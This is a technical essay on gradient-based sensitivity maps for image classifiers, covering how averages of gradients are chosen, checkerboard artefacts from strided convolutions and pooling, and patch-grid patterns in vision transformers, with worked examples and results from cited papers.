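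Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, complain that earlier work with derivatives did not justify its choice of average, and they offer a justification. They give every sample in the dataset its own small perturbation and define sensitivity as the largest total response that perturbations of a given total size can produce. This maximum depends on how one measures the two totals. If each sample's perturbation can be as large as ε and the total response is the sum of the absolute output changes, the maximum is proportional to mean|g|. If the total response is instead the square root of the summed squared changes, the maximum is proportional to the root mean square, √mean(g²). If perturbations and responses are both totaled as the square root of their summed squares, the maximum is proportional to the largest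 |g| in the dataset, and it is reached by perturbing only the most sensitive sample.

These are all cases of one formula, the power mean:

M(α) = (mean of |g|^α)^(1/α)

The formula gives the absolute average at α = 1 and the root mean square at α = 2, and it approaches the largest value as α grows without limit. For pixel E, the result is 2 for every α. For pixel D, it is 1.5 at α = 1 and 3 at α = 2, and it approaches 6 as α grows, overtaking E at α ≈ 1.26. Pizarroso and colleagues propose plotting the whole curve, since a steep rise shows that an input matters strongly in only part of the data. The signed mean, which arises only when every image gets the same change and opposite responses can cancel, isn't part of this family.

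Squared averages are also more sensitive to a few extreme images. Campolongo and colleagues consider squared effects as an alternative to μ* and note that absolute values are more robust. Suppose |g| is 1 in 999 images and 50 in one. That one image raises the absolute average from 1 to 1.05 and the root mean square from 1 to 1.87. An isolated bright pixel in a mean-square map may therefore come from a single unusual image, and comparing it with the absolute map is a quick way to check.

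The argument for squares, besides the noise formula, is their connection with variance. In sensitivity analysis, the standard measure of an input's importance is its total Sobol' index, the share of the output's variance that involves that input, alone or in combination with others. It is expensive to compute directly. Kucherenko and Iooss survey results that bound it from above by a mean-square derivative. For independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an output with variance V,

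total Sobol' index ≤ mean(g²)/(π²V)

*Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) extended the bound to a wider class of input distributions. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures and their link with Sobol sensitivity indices* (2016) gives only a definition of the absolute average, as a generalisation of Morris's measure, alongside the definition of the mean square.

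The bound requires independent inputs, so it does not apply to photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. It does apply to a map made from uniform random noise, and the forward passes already provide the logits needed to estimate V. A low value in such a map is therefore good evidence that the pixel contributes little to the logit's variation over noise images.

A high value is much weaker evidence. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) warns that the bound can be too large to be useful, and that the underlying inequality fails for some heavy-tailed distributions. For example, in the function x₁ + 0.1 sin(20πx₂), with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sine term has steep slopes but a small amplitude. Its mean-square slope is 19.7, against 1 for x₁, yet x₂ accounts for only about 6% of the variance.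 Kucherenko and Iooss likewise say that the two rankings can be very different for highly non-linear models.

### Pairs of pixels and the average gradient outer product

A mean-square map treats each pixel separately, which works for independent noise but not for a change that covers several pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels both have gradients of +3, −3, +3 and −3 across four images. Brightening both by 0.1 moves the output by 0.6 in every image, up or down. If the second pixel has gradients of −3, +3, −3 and +3 instead, the two effects cancel in every image. The mean-square map shows 9 at both pixels in either case.

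The missing information is the average product of the two gradients, which is 9 when they move together and −9 when they oppose each other. The average gradient outer product is the table of all such averages:

M = average over images of g gᵀ

Here g is the input gradient written as a column, and the entry in row i and column j of M is the average of gᵢgⱼ. The diagonal entries are the averages of gᵢ², so the diagonal of M is the mean-square map. Adding the same small pattern d to every image produces a mean squared change of dᵀMd in the output. For the two pixels that move together, this is 0.01 × (9 + 9 + 9 + 9) = 0.36, the square of 0.6. Computing all of M is hardly practical for images of normal size. With 150,528 pixel values, M has about 23 billion entries, or about 90 gigabytes at four bytes each.

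Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, made this matrix prominent in deep learning. They studied fully connected networks, in which every pixel has its own weights instead of sharing a kernel with other positions. Multiplying the transpose of a layer's weight matrix by the weight matrix gives a second matrix that shows which inputs the layer amplifies. They propose that training makes this second matrix proportional to the average gradient outer product at the layer's input. In the first layer of networks trained on four face-classification tasks, the correlation between the two was at least 0.97. The mean-square map of such a network can therefore be approximated, up to a scale factor, from its first-layer weights without running any images.

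They also displayed the diagonal as a picture. For a network trained to recognise whether a person was wearing lipstick, with a test accuracy of 90.79%, this map was brightest around the eyes. When they replaced the lips in all test pictures with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.66%. When they replaced the eyes, using the map as a mask, it fell by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. The map had correctly shown that the network relied on the eyes, which few people would have guessed from the task. It could show this because eyes are in roughly the same place in all of these pictures.

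*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) traces the matrix back to statistical work that began with Härdle and Stoker in 1989. Statisticians also use a counterpart of the signed map, the average derivative estimator, to find the directions in which a function varies. An average of gradients is a single vector, so it can point in only one direction, a limitation noted in *On the acceleration of some empirical means with application to nonparametric regression* (2013). For X₁² − 0.5X₂, the mean gradient is (0, −0.5), which points along X₂ and misses X₁. The average gradient outer product has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal, so it shows both variables.

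Radhakrishnan and colleagues add in a footnote that the matrix is a covariance matrix if one first subtracts the mean gradient. On the diagonal, this amounts to

mean(g²) = (mean(g))² + variance of g

For pixel A the two terms are 0 and 9, and for pixel B they are 1 and 0. A mean-square map can't separate a steady effect from a fluctuating one. A signed map is supposed to show only the steady part, but with a limited number of images it shows some of the fluctuation too.

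### Sampling error in a signed map

Suppose the gradients at some pixel follow a normal distribution across images, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The signed sum over N images then has mean zero and standard deviation s√N, which is 31.6s for 1,000 images. A normal variable is on average 0.798 standard deviations from its mean, so the signed sum has an average magnitude of about 25s. The sum of the absolute gradients is about 0.798s × 1,000 = 798s. The signed sum is therefore about 3% as large as the absolute sum, but rescaling the map for display hides this difference.

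This remainder has a pattern if s differs between positions. For example, a vision transformer's gradients might average zero everywhere but have s = 1.3 at the centre of each patch and s = 1 at the edges. The signed sums would then average about 33 in size at the centres and 25 at the edges, with random signs. One pixel is weak evidence of this difference, because the size of its sum varies between sets of images by about 76% of the average. But the pattern repeats in 196 patches, and averaging the sizes over all of them reduces the error to about 5% if the patches are independent. A viewer would probably see a grainy grid, even though a fixed change has no average effect at any position.

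Summing over more images doesn't remove this grid. With 4,000 images instead of 1,000, the typical size of the sums doubles at both centres and edges, so the rescaled picture looks much the same. A nonzero true mean m would eventually exceed the random error, because its contribution to the sum grows with N rather than √N. The two are equal when N = (s/m)², which is 400 images for m = 0.05s and 10,000 for m = 0.01s.

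If Deng and Zhou kept the signs when they summed their gradients, their patch pattern could be a noisy picture of how strongly the gradients vary, a steady signed effect, or a mixture of the two. A noisy picture would still reflect a real property of the model, that its gradients are larger at the patch centres, but an absolute map would show this far more clearly.

Absolute and mean-square maps have much smaller relative errors. With normally distributed gradients and 1,000 images, the random error at one pixel is 2.4% of the value for the absolute average and 2.2% for the root mean square. It is 4.6% for the clipped average because about half the images contribute nothing, so matching the absolute map's precision takes nearly four times as many images.

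To test whether a signed map shows a nonzero true mean, one can split the images into two random halves, keeping near-duplicates in the same half, and correlate the two signed maps over all positions. If the true mean is zero everywhere, the correlation will be close to zero even though the same grid is visible in both maps. The maps have to keep their signs, because taking absolute values first would produce a positive correlation from the differences in s alone.

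Suppose s is the same everywhere and the true means differ between positions with a standard deviation of 0.05s. In a map made from 500 images, the true means have a variance of 0.0025s² and the random error has a variance of s²/500 = 0.002s². The expected correlation between the maps from the two halves is 0.0025/0.0045, or about 0.56. The map from all 1,000 images has half as much error variance, so about 71% of its variance between positions comes from differences in the true means.

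A high correlation doesn't establish that the grid is real, because the two half maps might share only a broad difference between the top and bottom of the picture. Multiplying the half maps position by position, then averaging the products separately for each offset within the patch, tests the grid itself. The random errors of the two halves are independent, so the expected product is the square of the true mean, with no contribution from s. If the products are clearly larger at the patch centres than at the edges, a fixed change to a central pixel has a stronger average effect on the output.

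## Checkerboard patterns in convolutional networks

A convolution with a stride of 2 produces a grid in the network's sensitivity map, even though its weights are the same at every position. The kernel skips every other starting position, so some pixels lie under it more often than their neighbours do. Averaging over more pictures doesn't remove the grid, because it comes from the layers.

### Counting how often a layer uses each pixel

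If a kernel 3 pixels wide moves 2 pixels at a time along a row of pixels numbered from 0, its windows cover pixels 0 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6 and so on. Away from the ends of the row, each even-numbered pixel lies in two windows and each odd-numbered pixel lies in one.

In an image, the number of windows that contain a pixel is its row's count times its column's count. A pixel whose row and column both have a count of 2 therefore lies in four windows, and every 2 by 2 block of pixels has counts of 4, 2, 2 and 1.

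| Kernel width, with stride 2 | Counts in a row | Counts in an image | Highest count divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | no limit |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 4, 2, 2, 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 4, 3 | 16, 12, 12, 9 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 4, 4 | 16, 16, 16, 16 | 1 |

In general, the counts are equal when the stride divides the kernel width. A 1 by 1 kernel with stride 2 is an extreme case of unequal counts, because it skips three pixels in four. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both contain such layers, and that the skipped positions get no gradient from them. These positions still get a gradient through the main convolutions, because the 1 by 1 layer is on a shortcut that runs alongside them. The main route has a 3 by 3 kernel with stride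 2. With the usual padding of one zero on each side, the shortcut uses only the positions that the 3 by 3 kernel uses once, so the combined counts in each 2 by 2 block of pixels are 4, 2, 2 and 2.

In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) described checkerboard patterns in images generated by neural networks. Such networks often enlarge their feature maps with a transposed convolution, which spreads each value of a small map over a window of a larger one. If the windows overlap unevenly, the image gets a checkerboard pattern. Odena et al. also pointed out that the gradients of image models can have the same pattern, because the backward pass of an ordinary convolution is a transposed convolution.

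They saw signs of this in two experiments. The first used DeepDream, a program that repeatedly changes a picture along the gradient of a network's features. It produced severe artefacts when the network stayed in the same position relative to the picture. Shifting the network by a different amount at each step reduced the artefacts. In the second experiment, they trained image generators against a discriminator, a network that classifies pictures as real or generated and whose input gradient guides the generator's training. The generated pictures showed a strong pattern with a period of two pixels when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, but only a very mild one when that layer was an ordinary convolution.

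### From counts to gradients

A count is only the number of terms in a gradient, so the size of the gradient also depends on the terms themselves. Let a 3-wide kernel have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and let uᵢ be the gradient at output i. With stride 2, the backward pass gives

gradient at a pixel in one window = w₂uᵢ

gradient at a pixel in two windows = w₃uᵢ + w₁uᵢ₊₁

If all the weights are equal and all the u's are equal, the second pixel has twice the gradient of the first. If the u's are instead independent, with mean zero and the same variance, the terms partly cancel because their signs often differ. The second pixel's mean-square gradient is still twice the first's, but its typical absolute gradient is only √2 times as large. In an image, a 3 by 3 kernel would then give a ratio of 4 between the most and least sensitive pixels in a mean-square map and a ratio of 2 in an absolute map. For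 the 7 by 7 kernel of a ResNet's first layer, the ratios would be 1.78 and 1.33.

Trained weights, however, are not all equal. Suppose the weights are 1, 2 and 1. If the u's are equal, a pixel in one window gets 2u and a pixel in two windows gets u + u, so the uneven counts leave no pattern. If the u's are independent, the mean squares are proportional to 2² = 4 and 1² + 1² = 2, so the pixel in one window is more sensitive even though the layer uses it less often.

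Equal counts don't guarantee an even map either. *One-to-Many Network for Visually Pleasing Compression Artifacts Reduction* (2016) gives the example of a 4-wide kernel with stride 2 that enlarges a uniform input. The output alternates between w₂ + w₄ and w₁ + w₃, so it is uniform only if the two sums are equal. Odena and colleagues also observed that networks with even overlap often learn kernels that produce a checkerboard, though it seems milder.

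Even a kernel whose positions don't overlap can produce a checkerboard pattern. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2 by 2 kernel with stride 2 and weights of 1, 1, 1 and −1. The gradient of its summed outputs is 1 at three pixels in each block and −1 at the fourth. This pattern would appear in a signed or clipped map but not in an absolute or mean-square map, because the four gradients have the same magnitude. If the fourth weight were 0.5, a pattern would appear in all four types of map.

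*Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (Kinoshita and Kiya, 2020) gives an exact condition for avoiding the pattern when the u's are equal. For stride 2, the kernel must be the convolution of a 2 by 2 block of ones with some other kernel. In one dimension, convolving (1, 1) with (a, b) gives (a, a + b, b), whose middle weight equals the sum of the outer two. The weights 1, 2 and 1 fit this form with a = b = 1. Kinoshita and Kiya consider the condition hard to meet exactly through training, so they enforce it with a fixed layer.

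### Longer periods from stacked layers

A second layer with stride 2 also uses its inputs unevenly, but these inputs are two pixels apart in the image, so its pattern repeats every four pixels. Counting the routes from each pixel to the outputs gives the combined pattern. With two 3-wide layers of stride 2, the counts along a row of pixels are 3, 2, 3 and 1, repeating every four pixels. With three such layers, they are 4, 3, 5, 2, 5, 3, 4 and 1, repeating every eight. Across a two-dimensional image, the counts for three layers range from 1 to 25.

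A ResNet has five steps with stride 2, so its map can contain periods of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. With the usual padding, its 7 by 7 convolution and 3 by 3 max pooling give route counts that repeat as 5, 6, 4, 6 along a row of pixels. Over the whole image, the counts range from 16 to 36, a ratio of 2.25, compared with 1.78 for the convolution alone. These counts include every possible route through the pooling layer, but max pooling sends the gradient along only one route in each window.

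Layers with stride 1 can weaken the pattern, and Odena and colleagues found them quite effective at this in image generators. If a backward pass brings gradients of 2, 1, 2 and 1 to a 3-wide layer with equal weights and stride 1, the sums are 4, 5, 4 and 5, so the ratio of larger to smaller values falls from 2 to 1.25. But this only helps if such a layer lies between the uneven layer and the pixels. In a ResNet, the first layer has a stride of 2, so nothing smooths its pattern before it reaches the image. VGG16, an older network, begins with two layers of stride 1.

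### The dead pixel test

Kim and colleagues came across the checkerboard pattern while measuring how large an area of the image a ResNet uses. They fitted a two-dimensional bell curve to the effective receptive field of each of nine pretrained networks from the ResNet family. The fits were good but not perfect, and the size of the field didn't track accuracy. When they looked at the fields themselves, they saw a checkerboard inside the bell shape.

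The dead pixel test then showed a checkerboard in the map of the final output too. Kim and colleagues show maps for ResNeXt-101-32x8d, a ResNet variant that splits its convolutions into parallel groups. The pattern is visible in the maps for the central feature at two depths and in the output map. They attribute it to odd-sized kernels with stride 2. The term "dead pixel" is somewhat too strong, since they call the weak pixels "partially dead" and say that all pixels contribute to the output.

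For a map R with 224 by 224 values, the formulas for their two indices of unevenness are

L₁ = sum of (|R(i+1, j) − R(i, j)| + |R(i, j+1) − R(i, j)|) / (2 × 224 × 223)

L₂ = sum of (|R(i+1, j) − 2R(i, j) + R(i−1, j)| + the same for columns) / (2 × 224 × 222)

The row 1, 3, 1, 3 has an average first difference of 2 and an average second difference of 4. The steady slope 1, 2, 3, 4 has averages of 1 and 0, so L₂ is better at separating a checkerboard from a gradual change across the image. The pattern 1, 1, 3, 3, which has a period of four, has averages of 1 and 2 over a long row. These are half the values for a period of two, so both indices give the most weight to the finest pattern.

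To repair the networks, they pad each odd-sized kernel with stride 2, adding a row of zeros at the bottom and a column of zeros on the right, so a 7 by 7 kernel becomes 8 by 8 and a 3 by 3 kernel becomes 4 by 4. They also enlarge the 3 by 3 pooling and the 1 by 1 convolutions on the shortcuts. Then they fine-tune the old and new weights together on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs in 101 classes. Both indices fell in all the networks they repaired, and the checkerboard disappeared from the pictures.

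They compared the original and padded networks on two tasks. The first was ordinary classification on Caltech-101, with test accuracy averaged over three runs. For the second, they painted a black or pure red 8 by 8 square at a random place in each Caltech-101 picture and trained networks from scratch to tell the two colours apart. They recorded the first epoch, or pass through the training data, at which test accuracy exceeded 90%, and averaged this over five runs.

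| Network | Caltech-101 accuracy, original | Caltech-101 accuracy, padded | Epochs to 90% on squares, original | Epochs to 90% on squares, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 95.28% | 94.07% | 28.2 | 10.2 |
| Wide-ResNet-101-2 | 95.14% | 94.09% | 28.0 | 14.2 |
| ResNeXt-101-32x8d | 95.58% | 94.75% | 21.8 | 8.8 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the imbalance helps in general vision tasks but does harm in some special ones. They suggest that it helps as dropout does, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, and that it makes a shifted picture look like a new one, which adds variety to the training data. For the squares, they suggest that an uneven network fails to separate the size of a change from its position.

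### What else the repair changed

The fall in accuracy is small compared with the variation elsewhere in the same paper. The drop attributed to padding is 1.2 points, or about 17 of roughly 1,370 test images. The unmodified ResNet-101 scores 95.28% on Caltech-101 in this comparison but 92.71%, or 2.6 points lower, in another experiment with the same stated training procedure. All three networks lost accuracy, but three changes would go in the same direction by chance one time in four.

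If the loss is real, it could still have a cause other than a more even map. An 8 by 8 kernel has 31% more weights than a 7 by 7 one, and a 4 by 4 kernel has 78% more than a 3 by 3 one. Adding zeros on only two sides also shifts the kernel's centre by half a pixel. The pooling layer is a bigger problem because it has no weights to set to zero. Its output immediately changes from the largest of 9 values to the largest of 16, while later layers still have weights that suit the smaller window.

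The padding also shows why counting isn't enough. Adding the zeros makes each padded convolution's counts equal but doesn't change what it computes, so its gradients are initially the same. The checkerboard must therefore have disappeared because fine-tuning changed the weights, the pooling windows grew, or both. A map made after padding but before fine-tuning would show how much of the change is due to the pooling.

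The result with the squares is much larger than the one for accuracy, but its explanation has a gap. Any 8 by 8 square contains exactly 16 pixels of each of the four kinds in a 2 by 2 pattern, wherever it lies. Position also makes no difference for patterns with a period of four or eight, because the square covers a whole number of periods. If these patterns were the only variation in the linear model that Kim and colleagues use, turning the square from black to red would therefore change the output by the same amount at every position. Only longer periods, or broad differences across the image, could make the position matter. Random cropping and resizing during training would weaken this objection if they change the size of the squares.

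More simply, the larger kernels themselves may help. The shortcuts in the padded networks use every position, while those in the original networks discard three in four. One could test this by enlarging the 3 by 3 kernels to 5 by 5, which adds even more weights but leaves uneven counts of 9, 6, 6 and 4. If these networks also learn the squares in ten epochs, an even map isn't the reason.

Kinoshita and Kiya's repair adds no trainable kernel weights, and it had the opposite effect on accuracy. They put a fixed layer that averages 2 by 2 blocks in front of each convolution with stride 2. In one dimension, averaging two neighbours and then applying a 3-wide kernel is the same as applying a 4-wide kernel with weights

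(w₁, w₁ + w₂, w₂ + w₃, w₃)/2

The sums at alternate positions are equal for any values of w₁, w₂ and w₃. Kinoshita and Kiya trained four networks from scratch on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Test accuracy rose from 58.5% to 67.1% in a simple network, 79.5% to 84.0% in VGG8, 81.2% to 86.2% in ResNet-18 and 85.2% to 86.3% in ResNet-101.

They credit the improvement to the absence of checkerboard patterns from the gradients during training. But the averaging also blurs the forward pass. For example, when a 3-wide kernel with stride 2 is applied to a row of pixels that alternates between +1 and −1, the output is the same at every position (w₁ − w₂ + w₃ or its negative), just as it would be for a uniform row. This confusion of fine detail with coarse detail is called aliasing. The averaging layer prevents it by turning the alternating row into zeros. These networks also trained without data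 augmentation and fitted nearly all their training images perfectly, so a little blur may simply have reduced overfitting.

The two sets of experiments use different repairs, datasets and training, and neither changes the gradients without also changing the forward pass. It is still unknown whether an uneven map in itself makes a network more or less accurate.

### Max pooling

Odena and colleagues noticed a less regular fine pattern beside the checkerboard and suspected that max pooling caused it. Later work supports this. In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2024), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues computed gradients for 1,000 images and broke each gradient down into spatial frequencies, from broad variations to differences between neighbouring pixels. They averaged the strength at each frequency over the images and fitted a line to the averages. The steeper the line's downward slope, the less fine detail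 the gradients contain.

In a ResNet50 and a VGG16, the amount of fine detail in the gradient jumped each time the backward pass went through a max-pooling layer. Untrained networks behaved similarly, so training isn't the cause. With average pooling instead, there was much less fine detail. According to the appendix, average pooling also replaced the strided convolutions in the modified ResNet50, so VGG16, which downsamples only in its pooling layers, gives the cleaner comparison. In VGG16, max pooling with a stride of 1 added less fine detail than with a stride of 2, but going from 2 to 4 made little difference.

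The contrast between max and average pooling comes from the backward pass. If a 2 by 2 pooling window receives a gradient of 1, max pooling passes 1 to the largest value and 0 to the other three, while average pooling passes 0.25 to each. Max pooling therefore creates sharp differences between neighbours in each individual gradient.

This finding applies to single images, however, and much of the effect should disappear from a sensitivity map, because which of the four values is largest depends on the image. If each position has the largest value in a quarter of the images, all four have an average gradient of 0.25, the same as with average pooling. Muzellec and colleagues average the strengths of the frequencies rather than the gradients, so fine detail that falls in different places in different images adds up in their measure but would even out in a map.

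Overlapping pooling windows leave a pattern in the gradients. In a ResNet's 3 by 3 max pooling with stride 2, a position can be in four, two or one of the windows. If every position in a window is equally likely to hold the largest value, the average gradients are in the ratio 4:2:2:1. The differences may be larger in smooth parts of a feature map, because the largest value on a slope is at the edge of the window, often in a corner, and four windows share each corner position.

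### Smoothing the gradient afterwards

Muzellec and colleagues propose FORGrad, a filter that removes all gradient frequencies above a cut-off. For each network and type of saliency map, they use 1,280 images to choose the cut-off that maximizes the maps' faithfulness, defined as the insertion score minus the deletion score. The deletion score tracks the class probability as the pixels that the map rates highest are removed, and should be low. The insertion score tracks the probability as those pixels are added to a blank image, and should be high.

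The filter raised faithfulness from 0.18 to 0.28 for plain gradients of ResNet50, and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. The SmoothGrad result is close to the 0.41 of RISE, a method that tests many masked copies of each image and took about thirteen times as long. In one example the best cut-off was 10 cycles per image, which removes detail finer than about 22 pixels. A checkerboard with a period of two pixels has 112 cycles in a 224-pixel image, so the filter would erase it completely from a sensitivity map. Filtering may make a saliency map more useful, but it doesn't change the slope at each pixel, which a sensitivity map is meant to show.

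Herdt and colleagues change the calculation inside the network instead. They tested three repairs for convolutions with stride 2:

- In the backward pass only, they take the gradient that the layer sends back, make four copies shifted by zero or one pixel in each direction, and average them.
- In the forward pass, they run the layer on four shifted copies of its input and average the outputs, which changes the gradient in the same way.
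- In a surrogate network, they replace the layer with two convolutions of stride 1 and a smooth downsampling step between them, and train these to reproduce the original layer's output.

They measure the noise by total variation, the summed difference between neighbouring values. This resembles L₁, except that they first divide the map by its mean absolute value.

| Version | ResNet34 accuracy on ImageNet | ResNet50 accuracy on ImageNet | Average reduction in total variation, four networks |
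|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.29% | 76.15% | |
| Averaging in the backward pass | 73.29% | 76.15% | 19.5% |
| Averaging in the forward pass | 53.25% | 73.00% | 21.8% |
| Surrogate network | 73.12% | 76.05% | 12.6% |

Averaging in the forward pass is the same operation as Kinoshita and Kiya's fixed layer, apart from a constant factor and the image border. Kinoshita and Kiya trained their networks with the layer in place, and accuracy improved. When Herdt and colleagues added the averaging to an already trained ResNet34, its accuracy fell by 20 points. Trained networks evidently depend on the fine detail that the averaging removes.

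The backward repair doesn't change the predictions, but the result is no longer the gradient of any part of the original network, so it doesn't measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes. The surrogate's gradients are true gradients, but of a different network. With DeepLift, a more elaborate saliency method, the surrogate's maps also had a deletion score 11.8% higher (worse) than the original's. Herdt and colleagues think this is because the original network relies on fewer pixels. If they are right, the checkerboard in the original maps contained some information about the network as well as noise.

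Because they study maps of hidden layers, they leave the first downsampling layer unrepaired, so the finest pattern in a map of the input image would remain. They describe the input maps of the original ResNet34 as smooth and its hidden maps as full of checkerboards. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues, but the 7 by 7 kernel next to the pixels covers its input much more evenly than the 3 by 3 kernels deeper in the network, and a weak regular pattern can be hard to see in the map of a single image.

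### Networks without overlapping kernels

ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows from transformer design, would be a good test of the counting argument. *Convolutions and More as Einsum* (2023) lists the layers of ConvNeXt's base version. The first layer has a 4 by 4 kernel with stride 4, and the three later downsampling layers have 2 by 2 kernels with stride 2. These four layers have no padding and their windows lie side by side, so every pixel has a count of 1. The 7 by 7 convolutions in between have stride 1.

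ConvNeXt has no uneven overlap, but its sensitivity map may still have a grid with a period of four pixels, because each of the 16 positions in a 4 by 4 window has its own weights, which are the same in every window. The patch embedding of a vision transformer has the same structure with larger windows, and Deng and Zhou attribute the transformer's patch pattern to this reuse of weights. ConvNeXt's later layers could add patterns with periods of 8, 16 and 32 pixels, though its 7 by 7 convolutions should smooth these.

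Nobody seems to have published a summed-gradient map of ConvNeXt, and the available measurements are indirect. When Muzellec and colleagues applied their filter to ConvNeXt, the faithfulness of plain gradients rose from −0.01 to 0.06, while for a vision transformer it rose only from 0.09 to 0.10. This suggests that ConvNeXt's gradients contain fine detail that makes saliency maps worse, even though none of its downsampling kernels overlap. These results don't show whether the detail forms a fixed grid.

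More direct evidence comes from B-cos networks, which are designed so that the output for each image is exactly a weighted sum of its pixel values. A map of each pixel's contribution to that sum serves as the explanation of the output. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) reports grid patterns in such maps for ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-50, and attributes them to downsampling. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) trained B-cos versions of ResNet-50 and two sizes of ConvNeXt on chest X-rays. They attribute the grids to aliasing and replace each stride-2 convolution with a stride-1 convolution and a downsampling step that first removes fine detail.

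In Arya and colleagues' examples from ResNet-50, the grid disappears. For ConvNeXt, the evidence is how well the maps overlap with boxes drawn around signs of pneumonia. This overlap rose from 1.4% to about 2% in the base ConvNeXt, and from 4.7% to about 10% in ResNet-50. The increase was statistically significant for every network and dataset, which suggests that downsampling can distort these maps even when its windows don't overlap. But the new layers also blur the features and change the whole network, and the maps' overlap with the boxes is very low either way. A standard ConvNeXt also has a stride of 4 in its first layer, which would produce the finest grid, but they describe replacing only layers with a stride of 2.

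The missing map would be easy to make. At 224 × 224 pixels, ConvNeXt's first layer has 56 × 56 = 3,136 windows. Averaging an absolute map over all of them, as with a transformer's patches, gives one value for each of the 16 pixel positions in a window, with up to 56 times less random error than a single pixel. If these values differ by more than that error, ConvNeXt has a grid that overlap can't explain.

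## The patch pattern in vision transformers

Deng and Zhou's maps of vision transformers show a grid that repeats with the patch size. Within each patch, pixels at the centre have higher values than those at the edges. The pattern appears consistently across the open-source models they tested, with both photographs and noise. Deng and Zhou present the maps as pictures and give no number for how much higher the central values are.

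Uneven overlap can't be the cause, because a 16-wide kernel with a stride of 16 uses every pixel exactly once.

Deng and Zhou began with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes computed to mislead a model. Earlier studies had found patch-like stripes in the adversarial examples of vision transformers. Differences in texture between patches would be enough to make their outlines visible, but Deng and Zhou suspected that the gradients also differ between the edges and centre of each patch. They attribute the pattern in their maps to the shared weights of the patch embedding.

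### The gradient inside a patch

Following *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (2023), let x be the 768 pixel values of one patch and Wx + b its patch vector, where W holds the shared weights and b includes the position embedding. Let h be the gradient at that vector, which tells how fast the logit changes as each entry of the vector changes. If pixel value u rises by a small amount, the vector changes by that amount times w_u, the column of W that belongs to u. The input gradient is therefore

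gradient at u = w_u·h

The position embedding drops out of this formula, so it can affect the gradient only through h.

Suppose the vector h has two entries, a pixel at the edge of the patch has the column (0.5, 1), and a pixel at the centre has the column (1, 0). If h is (2, −1) for one image, the gradient is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0 at the edge and 2 at the centre. If h is (1, 2) for another, the gradients are 2.5 and 1. The centre pixel has the larger gradient in the first image and the edge pixel has the larger gradient in the second, even though the columns are the same.

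Squaring the gradient and averaging over images gives the mean-square map:

mean square at u = w_uᵀ C w_u

where C is the average of hhᵀ. The signed map is simply w_u·mean(h). The absolute map has no formula this short, but if the entries of h follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, it equals 0.798 times the square root of the mean square and ranks the pixels in the same order.

The columns w_u are the same in every patch. If C is also the same in every patch, or differs only by a constant factor, the map is one 16 by 16 pattern repeated 196 times, with some patches brighter than others. Shared weights explain why the pattern repeats, but not why the centres are higher than the edges, because the same formula would also repeat a pattern with bright edges.

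For the two example columns, first let C be diag(1, 1), so the two entries of h are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. The edge pixel then has a mean-square gradient of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and the centre pixel has 1. Now let C be diag(1, 0.1), so that the output depends less on the second entry. The edge pixel's mean-square gradient falls to 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, while the centre pixel's stays at 1. By this measure, the centre pixel is now nearly three times as sensitive as the edge pixel, although W has not changed.

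The example also shows that shared weights don't guarantee that the pattern repeats across patches. A patch with the first C would have a bright edge, while a neighbour with the second would have a bright centre. The regular grid in Deng and Zhou's maps therefore suggests that C is similar enough across patches to preserve the pattern.

### Separating the weights from the rest of the model

If C is a multiple of the identity matrix, the mean square at u is proportional to the squared length of w_u. A first check, which needs no images, is to sum the squared weights in the red, green and blue columns for each of the 256 pixel positions in a patch and display the sums as a 16 by 16 picture. A bright centre would mean that longer columns alone could produce the pattern in the map. If the picture is flat, the centre peak must come from C together with the directions of the columns. For a map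 that averages the colour channels before squaring, the check should also average the three columns before squaring.

The check isn't conclusive, because C can outweigh a difference in column length. The mean square lies between the squared column length times the smallest eigenvalue of C and the squared length times the largest. In the example, the second C has eigenvalues of 0.1 and 1, so one column could have up to ten times the squared length of another and still not give a larger gradient.

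Measuring C settles the question and is practical. In the base-sized vision transformer, h has 768 entries, so C has about 590,000, compared with 23 billion for the average gradient outer product of the whole image. The backward pass already computes h before it reaches the pixels. If hhᵀ is averaged over both images and patches, w_uᵀCw_u equals the mean-square map averaged over its 196 patches. Dividing this by the squared length of w_u leaves the direction factor. For the second C in the example, the edge pixel has a squared length of 1.25 and a direction factor of 0.28, which multiply to 0.35. The centre pixel has 1 for both, so its product is 1. The centre peak here comes entirely from direction, because the centre column points in the direction in which the rest of the model is most sensitive.

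Deng and Zhou saw the pattern with both photographs and noise. This is some evidence that it comes from the weights, since switching between the two kinds of input changes C but not W. The evidence isn't strong, because the later layers also stay the same and may make the output depend on the same few directions for both.

### How the centre peak develops in training

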